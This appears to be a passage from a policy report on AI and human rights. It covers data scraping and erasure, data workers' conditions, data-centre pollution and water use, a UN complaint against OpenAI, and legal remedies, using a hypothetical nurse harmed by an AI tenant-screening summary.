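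Although their conclusions differ, the regulators and Amnesty both reject indiscriminate collection. Amnesty defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". If good filters count as protection, a careful developer could avoid the ban. If protection means that no personal data may be included without consent, almost no large model could comply, since even a news archive names people who never agreed to it. Amnesty should clarify which it means. Under the EU's approach, whether a model is lawful depends on what its developer did to limit the data, so the quality of the filters matters a great deal.

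### Filters and opt-outs

The draft EU guidelines recommend that developers set precise criteria before collecting data, skip sites that consist largely of sensitive material, and consider using artificial data instead of personal data. After collection, software can search for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers and delete or replace them.

Even an accurate filter misses a lot of private information at this scale. If 5% of a billion pages contain private contact details and the filter catches 98% of those, a million such pages remain. Pattern matching can remove a phone number, but it is poor at finding private facts in ordinary sentences. It would probably keep "the dentist's wife in our village has started drinking again", from which any neighbour could identify her.

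A website's owner can opt out of scraping by publishing a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away, or by using a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the draft, developers should avoid sites that use either measure. A regulator can easily check this, because server logs show which crawlers visited. But the choice belongs to the site's owner, so if the owner of a gossip site allows crawlers, the people discussed there have no say in that decision.

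Some companies also let individuals opt out of having their data used for training. Amnesty International finds the options at Google and Meta neither comprehensive nor effective, because they don't cover data already scraped from elsewhere on the web. Someone who opts out of Meta's training may still appear in a friend's blog post that a third party has copied into a public dataset. Opting out also doesn't alter a model the company has already trained.

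Auditors could test whether opt-outs work without seeing the dataset by publishing pages about invented people, each with a distinctive made-up detail, and putting an opt-out on half of the pages. If a later model could complete the details from the opted-out pages more often than chance, the developer or one of its suppliers would have ignored the opt-out. If it could not, that would be weaker evidence that the opt-out was respected, since models don't retain most of what appears only once in their training data.

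### Why a model can't easily forget a person

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Staff can find and delete a person's record in an ordinary database, but a language model has no such record. During training, each passage slightly changes a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters, and later passages change the same ones again, so what the model has learned about one person is mixed up with grammar, geography and facts about other people.

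Developers have four main ways to respond to a deletion request.

| Method | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Deletes the data and trains the model again from the beginning | Reliable if it finds every copy, but far too expensive for each request |
| Partial retraining | Divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the affected ones | Saves little once many requests arrive, and the combined model may perform worse |
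| Unlearning | Trains the finished model further so that it stops giving the information | May only hide the information, and can damage related knowledge |
| Output filter | Blocks answers about the person | Leaves the information in the model and can block answers about others with the same name |

Partial retraining saves little work once deletion requests accumulate. Suppose a developer divides its data into ten parts and 20 people ask for deletion, each of whom appears in one randomly chosen part. Each part has only a 12% chance of containing none of them, so the developer should expect to retrain about nine of the ten. Most people appear in more than one place, which can raise that number further.

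Proving that a deletion has worked is just as hard. In 2023, ordinary questions to ChatGPT would have suggested that it held no personal data, but researchers found an unusual command that made it output some. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. In a copyright case, a Munich court found that simple prompts could make OpenAI's models reproduce song lyrics, which appear on many web pages. Models are less likely to reproduce a private fact word for word if it appears only once, but they could reproduce one that has spread widely, such as a leaked home address.

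A workable compromise would be to block the information immediately with an output filter, remove it from the dataset, and train the next model without it. The developer should then tell the person which of these steps it has completed. None of these steps changes copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so filtering before training matters most for open models.

### Data workers' pay and contracts

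Developers need people to prepare some of their training data. These workers label pictures, write example answers and mark chatbots' replies as good or bad. They often work for a contractor rather than the developer.

Reported pay for data work ranges from under $2 to hundreds of dollars an hour. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025), a student note in a Stanford law journal, cites 2023 reporting that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour processing violent text for ChatGPT. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, reports 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. One company advertised $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, and another advertised $24. These are advertised rates, so workers' actual earnings may differ.

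One American worker's experience shows why the hourly rate can mislead. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes Katya, a former journalist and marketer who appears under a false name because she feared retaliation. After AI had taken over much of her old job, she found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. The advertised pay started at $45 an hour, but she had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her which company's model she was training.

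The project paused two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. When Mercor next offered her work, it scheduled the introductory call for a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was to sign the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Her complaint was about job security, since she had liked the first job and thought it paid well.

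Unpaid time can also lower a worker's effective hourly wage. If someone earns $45 an hour for ten hours but spends another five on unpaid training and fifteen waiting for tasks, the $450 comes to $15 an hour. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Communications Workers of America produced with the campaign group TechEquity, American data workers described unpaid training and waiting, low wages, unclear performance measures and sudden loss of access to work, although they valued the flexibility. A union has reason to publicise bad conditions, and unhappy workers may be more likely to talk to one. But Katya's account fits the same pattern, even though her hourly rate was much higher.

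In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany investigated their own workplaces with their colleagues. Nineteen is too few to estimate typical wages, but workers may tell colleagues things they would hide from a manager or an auditor the company hired.

Kenyan workers have also formed the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better conditions. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that underpaid Kenyans still train AI, moderate content and work behind sexual chatbots. The worst conditions reported in 2023 therefore can't be dismissed as early problems with the first chatbots.

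### Trauma and supplier codes

Some data work is harmful in itself. A filter learns to recognise descriptions of child abuse or torture from examples that workers must read and label. To teach a model to write an autopsy report, workers must sort and annotate thousands of examples, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP. Safeguards that protect users from such material can therefore shift the harm to workers, and a developer that measures only harm to users will record an improvement.

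Developers can reduce the harm to workers without giving up the filter. They could reuse labelled examples instead of commissioning new ones, use software to sort the obvious cases, limit the hours anyone spends on violent material, and pay for counselling that continues after the contract ends. Workers also need to be able to refuse a task without losing their next one. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists a lack of mental health protection among the problems American workers face, so these measures are not yet standard even in a rich country.

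Developers share responsibility for these conditions with their contractors. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, holds the big technology firms responsible for the terms. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a developer contributes to the harm if it sets a price and a deadline that the contractor can meet only by underpaying workers, and it must then help to remedy that harm.

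OpenAI pointed Amnesty to its Supplier Code of Conduct, and Intel, the chip maker, said it holds suppliers to its standards. These are commitments, the lowest of the four levels of evidence. In their replies, neither company said whether any worker's pay or health improved as a result. To show an improvement, a developer could publish the median hourly pay at each contractor, including waiting and training time, before and after it introduced the code, and independent surveys of workers' mental health. It would also have to let contractors tell workers whose model they are training. Katya couldn't have complained to the developer because she didn't know who it was.

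### Power, water and local pollution

Data centres consume electricity and often water for cooling. *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026) cites International Energy Agency forecasts that the world's data centres will use twice as much electricity by 2030 and produce 70% more carbon emissions. AI accounts for three-quarters of the growth in electricity use. The forecasts imply that each unit of electricity will produce about 15% less carbon than now, which is far too little to offset the extra demand.

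Companies' own figures show the same trend. Amnesty International notes that Google's 2024 environmental report gave a 48% rise in its greenhouse gas emissions since 2019, and that Microsoft's emissions rose 29% between 2020 and 2024. Both companies blamed data centres, though not all data centres run generative AI.

The local effects of data centres are easier to connect to particular people. xAI powers a data centre in Memphis with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the civil rights organisation NAACP has sued over the pollution. According to *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*, by Earthjustice, the environmental lawyers who filed the case, the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases form smog, which can worsen asthma. The figure is for potential rather than measured emissions, and it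 comes from one side of the lawsuit. Residents would need continuous monitoring at their homes and schools to know what they are breathing.

Such pollution engages the right to health and the right to a healthy environment. Regional human rights systems in Africa and the Americas have recognised the latter since the 1980s, as Oxford Human Rights Hub's *AI Training, Data Centers, and the Right to a Healthy Environment* explains in its discussion of xAI in Memphis. Preventing Grok from producing any sexual images would not have helped someone with asthma in Southaven, who may never have used Grok.

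### Local consent and company promises

Data centres' water use matters most where water is scarce. Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile that has had years of drought, have fought a planned Google data centre. People in the dry Mexican state of Querétaro have resisted Amazon's. In Arizona, regulators reportedly approved an 8% increase in electricity production for data centres while rejecting plans to bring power to parts of the Navajo Nation, where some homes have no electricity. The regulators put the data centres' demand ahead of those homes', although the approval didn't cause their lack of power.

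Amnesty wrote to Microsoft about these environmental risks and raised its concerns about Querétaro with Amazon. Microsoft replied that it would be "water positive by 2030", was investing in carbon-free energy, and intended to keep its data centres' power costs off household bills. It also pointed to its largely unpublished human rights assessment of generative AI. Amazon also promised to be water positive by 2030, and said that its Querétaro design uses air cooling and needs no continuing supply of cooling water. It had also assessed its cloud business in 2025 and drawn up action plans, but Amnesty knows of no published version.

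A "water positive" company returns more water than it consumes, but not necessarily to the same place. For example, a company whose data centre takes 100 million litres from a dry valley is water positive if it restores 110 million litres to a wetter region, even though the valley is still 100 million litres short. Amazon's air cooling is better for Querétaro because it reduces local demand for water. However, air cooling generally needs more electricity than evaporative cooling, and Amazon told Amnesty little about its energy use.

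Claims about clean energy need the same scrutiny. Amazon says it has fully met its renewable energy goal, but a group of its employees objects that the company relies partly on low-quality certificates, which let a buyer claim renewable power without adding any to the grid. According to a joint civil society statement published by EPIC, Google and Microsoft now question whether they can meet their climate targets.

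Job training and community projects, which Microsoft also mentioned, may be welcome but can't replace consent. Before a council approves a data centre, residents should know its maximum demand for water and electricity in the driest month, the source of its backup power, and who pays for new power lines. They should also be able to turn the project down. In Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*, campaigners complain of secrecy in Southaven. Developers have some legitimate secrets, such as the layout of the computers, but residents don't need those to judge the effect on a well.

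### The complaint to UN experts about OpenAI

In early December 2026, the environmental law group ClientEarth and the research group Leitmotiv complained about OpenAI to the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, independent experts whom the Council appoints to report and advise on human rights. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) says the complaint asks the experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities for climate change and what the company must disclose. It lists effects on the rights to life, water, food, health and housing, among others.

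Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's activities could add 115.78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2030. Its press release compares this five-year total with the annual emissions of Norway and Ireland combined, which makes OpenAI's emissions look about five times as large as a comparison of annual figures would. Spread evenly, the estimate comes to about 23 million tonnes a year, which is under 0.05% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions but still a great deal for a single company.

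The estimate includes electricity, construction and components such as chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026). That article's figure of 127 million tons appears to be the same estimate in American short tons. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out the private gas plants that more data centres are building, or too high if OpenAI builds less than it plans. Sam Altman reportedly told staff that he aims for up to 250 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2033, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s colossal AI data center targets would consume as much electricity*. Running that capacity all year would take about 2,190 terawatt-hours of electricity.

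OpenAI replied that it works with partners that prioritise clean energy, but it has published no plan for reducing its emissions, which is the complaint's best point. OpenAI has a duty to report on its effects whatever its share of the world's emissions. It could correct a mistaken estimate by releasing its own.

The link between the emissions and particular victims is weaker, because nobody can trace a flooded house to one company's servers as one might trace smog to a nearby turbine. Nowak and van Veen, who work for the two groups, still write that OpenAI has a "direct, knock-on impact" on human rights. They also overstate the force of the UN Guiding Principles by counting them among the legal standards that bind companies. The more defensible claim is that OpenAI contributes to a serious collective harm and should reduce its share.

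The experts may now send OpenAI an "allegation letter" asking for answers, but they can't order the company to do anything. ClientEarth hopes a favourable view from the experts would help it hold AI companies to account in national courts.

### What due diligence laws cover

Some national and European laws make parts of due diligence mandatory. Johnston examined whether these laws apply to AI companies, and the table lists them as Johnston described them in 2025.

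| Law | Companies covered | Application to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | EU firms with over 1,000 staff and €450 million in turnover; foreign firms with over €450 million in EU turnover | Microsoft and Alphabet covered; OpenAI and Anthropic likely to follow |
| German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | Microsoft and Google covered; OpenAI and Anthropic not |
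| Norwegian Transparency Act | Larger firms resident in Norway or liable to tax there | Microsoft and Google covered; OpenAI and Anthropic apparently not |
| California Transparency in Supply Chains Act | Retailers and manufacturers with over $100 million in annual receipts | Covers slavery and trafficking in supply chains for physical goods, so probably not AI services |

The EU directive has the widest scope on paper because it covers services as well as goods and extends a company's duties back to the extraction of raw materials. A developer would have to investigate the conditions of its data labellers and the mines that supply copper and cobalt for its hardware. Amnesty has documented forced evictions at copper and cobalt mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. However, EU lawmakers have since raised the directive's thresholds and postponed its duties, so it will protect fewer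 people than Johnston expected, and will do so later.

Thresholds based on local staff work better for factories than for AI developers, because a developer can sell a chatbot to millions of Germans from an office in San Francisco and stay outside the German act. Johnston suggests that lawmakers could count turnover or users instead. The laws can still affect such a developer indirectly. If a German carmaker covered by the act uses a chatbot for customer service, it may have to ask the chatbot's supplier about labour conditions. The developer would find these questions harder to ignore if many customers asked them.

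Johnston concludes that AI companies are not meeting their existing duties. Norway's law gives outsiders a simple way to check, because anyone can ask a covered company in writing how it deals with its effects on human rights. A labeller in Nairobi could send such a request to Microsoft, but would first need to know that Microsoft was the client.

These laws suit scraping less well. They were written mainly with suppliers in mind, and people whose old forum posts end up in a dataset have no contract to supply them. The EU directive also covers a company's own operations, so it might apply to a developer that scrapes for itself. In most cases, though, the people who wrote the posts will still have to rely on privacy law, and they must first find out that a developer has their posts.

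## What official inquiries found about legal protection and remedy

Like people whose posts end up in a dataset, people harmed by an AI system's output often can't complain until they find out what happened. Since 2025, a committee of the British Parliament and two UN bodies have examined how well the law gives victims of AI harms the access to remedy that the UN Guiding Principles (UNGPs) call for.

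### A false report about a tenant

Suppose a nurse in Leeds applies to rent a flat. The letting agent gives her application and some search results to an AI tool, which writes a short summary of each applicant. The tool confuses her with another woman of the same name and lists that woman's fraud conviction in the nurse's summary. The agent picks someone else. A small software company sells the tool and pays a large developer to use its model. The nurse is not a customer of either company. To get redress, she has to do the following.

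1. Find out about the summary. The agent may tell her only that the flat has gone.
2. Obtain a copy. British data protection law lets her ask the agent for the personal data it holds about her, but this fails if the agent has already deleted the summary.
3. Have it corrected. She can ask the agent to remove the conviction and complain to the data protection regulator if it refuses. A correction does not get her the flat.
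4. Find out who is responsible. The agent may blame the software company, which may blame the model developer. Contracts she has never seen may determine which of them pays.
5. Prove her loss. If five equally strong candidates applied, an accurate summary would have given her only a 20% chance of the flat, so the agent can argue that the error cost her little.

Even if the agent compensates her, the tool may make the same mistake for the next agent, because neither the software company nor the developer has changed anything.

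Several of these problems appear in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. The committee found that people often don't know that AI is affecting them, and that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. In the nurse's case, the agent would probably have to pay, although it knows least about why the tool confuses people with the same name. British regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones, according to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

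In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the independent experts of the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights similarly concluded that remedy depends on transparency and that victims struggle to document and quantify their harm. They also found companies trying to shift responsibility to others. Spain's football league, for example, contested a fine over face and fingerprint checks in stadiums by arguing that it was not the one processing the data.

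### Eight tests for a complaint channel

A lawsuit over one lost flat could easily cost the nurse more than she or he would recover, so a company's own complaint channel may be the best hope of a remedy. Principle 31 of the UNGPs sets out eight criteria for judging whether such channels are effective.

| Test | What it would mean for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | She has reason to trust the people who handle her complaint |
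| Accessible | She can find the channel and use it without an account |
| Predictable | She knows the steps, the likely timetable and the possible results |
| Equitable | She can get the information and advice she needs to argue her case |
| Transparent | The company keeps her informed and publishes how the channel performs |
| Rights-compatible | The result respects her human rights |
| A source of continuous learning | The company uses her complaint to prevent the next mistake |
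| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consulted people like her about the channel and seeks an agreed solution |

OpenAI's web form for reporting content does fairly well on access, because anyone can fill it in. It does worse on predictability, because OpenAI left almost all of CCDH's test reports unanswered. The nurse might not even reach the form, since she saw a summary from another company's tool and may not know whose model produced it.

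Anthropic is more transparent, because it publishes totals for appeals, but only people who have lost their accounts can appeal. Microsoft's anonymous reporting channel is for employees, so a tenant rejected because of a faulty screening tool could not use it. These channels serve reasonable purposes, but none is designed to help an outsider get compensation for a false statement.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights gives the consultancy Accenture as a better example, because its procedure for AI complaints is open to staff and other people affected. The group doesn't report the procedure's results, so the example shows only that such a channel exists. The group also heard repeatedly that people should be able to ask for a human to review an AI decision. That would help the nurse a great deal, since an employee could compare her date of birth with the convicted woman's in a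 few minutes. But she could get the flat only if the reviewer had the authority to reopen her application.

### A single point of contact

When a remedy needs several companies, BSR proposes that one of them coordinate it and keep the victim informed, to prevent "finger-pointing". The nurse would make one complaint. Her contact at the coordinating company would get the agent to correct its file and reconsider her for the next vacancy, ask the software company to check dates of birth before it matches names, and find out whether the model needs further training.

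It is hard to decide which company should take this role. The nurse knows only the letting agent, which may have three employees and no influence over a large developer. The developer has engineers and money but may not know that the agent exists.

The evidence is also scattered. The agent has the summary, the software company has the instructions it adds to each request, and the developer may have a log of the model's answer. Each may refuse to share its records because they are confidential or could show that it was at fault. The coordinator would also be judging its own part in the harm.

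Cost is another obstacle. BSR accepts that it may be impossible to identify a single cause when several companies contributed to a harm, so a coordinator might fear paying for the other companies' mistakes. If all three had taken adequate precautions, each could also say that it was only linked to the harm and owed the nurse nothing.

Contracts could solve part of this by requiring the company that dealt with the victim to accept the complaint, and each supplier to name a contact, keep the relevant records and answer within a fixed time. The first company would pay any compensation and then recover a share from the others. This would be simple for the nurse, but a small agent would need insurance or a quick way to recover the money. The arrangement also wouldn't work for harms with no identifiable victims. For disinformation and large-scale job losses, BSR looks to courts, public bodies and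 nonprofits as well as companies.

### What the three inquiries recommended

The Joint Committee began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, technology firms, regulators and the minister for AI. The UN Working Group drew on written submissions from more than 75 states, businesses, civil society organisations and academics, and on interviews and consultations that included trade unions. The Working Group studied organisations that buy and use AI, mostly systems built for one task, so its findings apply more directly to the letting agent than to the developer of a general-purpose model.

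CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* summarises a report on due diligence for AI that the UN human rights office published in 2026. The report is mainly about what states must do when they develop, buy, use or regulate AI.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights | UN human rights office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out about AI use | A duty to disclose when and how organisations use systems with significant effects | Notice to the people affected; a public register of systems used by public and private bodies | A public register of systems used by governments |
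| Challenging the result | Stronger rules on automated decisions; one regulator to receive concerns | Burden of proof on businesses and public authorities | A right to challenge decisions made with AI |
| Due diligence | At every stage of the supply chain, according to role and risk | Throughout a system's life | Continuous, with duties for companies from data brokers to deployers |
| Limits on use | Some bans; prior approval for high-risk systems | A ban on systems that can't meet human rights standards | No use where serious risks can't be reduced |

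A register of government systems would not help the nurse, because it would not list a private agent's tool. The Working Group's register would list it, but she would have to think of looking there, so individual notice would help her more. The agent could give that notice in one sentence of its reply: "We used an AI summary of your application, and you can ask to see it."

The proposal on the burden of proof would change the most for her. Now she has to show that the false conviction cost her the flat, while the agent knows how it chose. Under the proposal, the agent would have to show that it would have rejected her anyway. The objection is that an honest small business may not have kept good records and could lose to a weak claim. A fair compromise would shift the burden only after the claimant had shown that the company used AI and that the AI's output about them was wrong.

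The Joint Committee also wants to stop companies from using a token employee as a defence. It says that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. For example, an agent who rejects the nurse after reading the summary for ten seconds has not meaningfully checked it.

The committee made 20 formal recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), some of which go well beyond remedy. One would prohibit the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and serious harm, including by escaping human control. Prior approval and bans could prevent grave harms, but they would do little for someone in the nurse's position, because a tool for summarising applications could probably pass a safety review and still confuse one person with another.

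None of the three inquiries measured how many people seek redress for AI harms or how many get it. Witness testimony is good evidence of gaps in the law, and the steps above can be checked against the law itself, but testimony can't show how common such cases are. A regulator could find out by asking a random sample of people refused a home, a job or a loan to request their records, then counting how many received an AI output, how many found an error in it and how many had it corrected.

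### Is new law needed in Britain?

The British government, by contrast, argued that existing laws already apply to AI developers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made this argument in his evidence to the committee, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He has a point, since data protection and equality law still apply when a company uses a model. But these laws are of little use to someone who can't find out which developer was involved.

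Regulators were more worried about resources, and told the committee in February 2026 that they needed more funding and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and none is dedicated to it. Their concern about resources also applies to the committee's plan for a single regulator. Having one place to complain would help the nurse, but not if a staff shortage left her complaint unread for a year.

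A second parliamentary committee reached a similar conclusion about remedy in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Another is the lack of mandatory incident reporting. Without it, a regulator can't tell when 50 letting agents have had the same problem.

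The government was due to answer the Joint Committee by 14 November but had not done so by 17 November, when campaigners and academics wrote to the prime minister asking for a law based on human rights. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) reproduces their complaint that the government "systematically overlooks" the human rights implications of AI. The late reply is weak evidence for that complaint, but it means the committee's recommendations have not yet helped anyone.

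### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates developers more directly than British law does. Its duties take effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of those that matter most for human rights.

| Duty | Who must comply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
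| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same dates |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Systemic risks include serious effects on fundamental rights across the EU, so a developer's assessment must cover more than cyberattacks and weapons. But most of the documentation goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. If a tool attributed someone else's criminal conviction to a nurse in Dublin, she could read the summary of the training data, but she couldn't learn from it why the error occurred.

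The EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. The deployer must set out who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. A housing authority that used a high-risk system to decide who gets public housing would have to do this assessment. A private letting agent normally would not, unless its tool judged applicants' creditworthiness. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights objects that the Act sets no clear point at which a deployer must abandon its plan, even after an assessment.

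Anyone can complain to a national regulator about a breach of the Act, but the regulator does not award compensation. Companies that build on a model have the right to complain to the EU's AI Office about its developer. The Working Group criticises the lack of any provision for public interest groups to make such complaints or to represent the people affected. These groups are the most likely to notice when one model has harmed hundreds of people in the same way.

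The Act mainly aims to prevent harm. In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor argue that AI regulation in general focuses too much on preventing harm and too little on repairing it. A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI output that did the damage. The European Commission withdrew it, leaving gaps that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, amid renewed calls for legislation.

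The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, fills some of those gaps. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim from the manufacturer whether or not they bought it. It also sets rules for when evidence must be disclosed and when a defect is presumed. But it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, so the victim of a fake sexual image might have a claim. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and the loss of a flat do not count on their own.

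### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty, known as the Framework Convention, requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI violates human rights, and to make sure people can get enough information to challenge a decision.

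The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but exempts national security and defence. Each state decides how far to apply it to other companies, which the UN Working Group regards as a gap in protection. The nurse would therefore have a stronger claim if a council had used the tool to allocate social housing than if a private agent had used it, although the same mistake would affect her in the same way.

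The convention binds only states that ratify it. Rijo notes that Britain has signed but not ratified it. The Joint Committee wants the proposed AI Bill to give the convention full effect, and the bill could also cover private companies.

### The OECD guidance and its critics

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026, asks companies that develop, supply or use AI to follow the four steps of due diligence, with a policy commitment at the start and help with remedy at the end. The guidance is voluntary, but it is linked to a complaints system. Governments that support the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must each run a National Contact Point, an office that offers mediation between a company and the people it has affected. The nurse could try to take a complaint about the model's developer to one of these offices. The office could publish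 its view of the case but could not make the developer attend or pay.

Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that works across Southeast Asia, rejects the OECD's guidance and raises several objections in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Linis-Dinco, 2026).

- The guidance promotes responsible AI as a source of "competitive advantage", which puts the company's interests before those of the people harmed.
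- Talk of "risk" turns violations that are already happening into probabilities for a company to manage.
- The guidance leaves out data labellers in countries such as the Philippines, who earn $1 to $3 an hour for processing graphic violence.
- When a state might use a company's technology for repression, the guidance asks the company only to "consider" what to do.

The last objection is the most serious, because a company can carefully consider selling surveillance tools to a government that imprisons its critics and still go ahead. Linis-Dinco cites Myanmar, where the telecom company Telenor handed over customers' data that the military junta used to hunt people down. For harm that severe, guidance should say when a company must refuse.

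The objection to the word "risk" goes too far. Under the UNGPs, risk means risk to people, and a company can't prevent harms without considering them before they happen. But Linis-Dinco is right that this vocabulary doesn't suit a labeller who is already traumatised and needs treatment and compensation. Appealing to competitive advantage is harmless if it persuades a reluctant board to pay for safeguards, but it gives the board no reason to compensate outsiders whose complaints never affect sales.

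Linis-Dinco wants to replace voluntary guidance with global legislation that taxes the owners of large technology companies and uses the money to fund community-led accountability bodies. Independent funding would help, because a body that depends on the industry may hesitate to rule against it. But governments would first have to agree on the tax, and a national law requiring companies to answer complaints could take effect much sooner.

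### Voluntary and binding measures

Voluntary measures have advantages. A developer can change its testing in a week, while a law may take years. Guidance can also cover companies in countries with no AI law. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no power to demand access to them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee nevertheless calls the institute's work "invaluable" and credits voluntary cooperation for it.

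The same committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, or that the company will act if the two disagree about the model's safety. The dispute over Grok's sexual images showed how much this can matter, because xAI could refuse the Canadian Privacy Commissioner's recommendation, while the Dutch court could back its order with daily penalties.

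Binding law has weaknesses too. Companies that are legally required to carry out assessments can produce documents that nobody acts on, and a small company may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. Detailed technical rules may also be out of date by the time they apply. The Joint Committee therefore proposes putting broad principles in the law and leaving the details to codes of practice, which regulators can update more quickly.

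The case for binding rules is strongest for remedy. A company has commercial reasons to test its product and satisfy its customers, but it gains little by compensating someone who has never paid it anything, and it may even gain by making complaints difficult. The law could impose a duty to tell people that AI helped to decide their case, keep the output for a fixed period, answer complaints by a deadline and repair proven harm. This duty would have given the nurse a copy of the summary while the flat was still empty. It would also leave open almost all choices about a model's design, and developers and civil society can reasonably disagree about how the law should regulate those.
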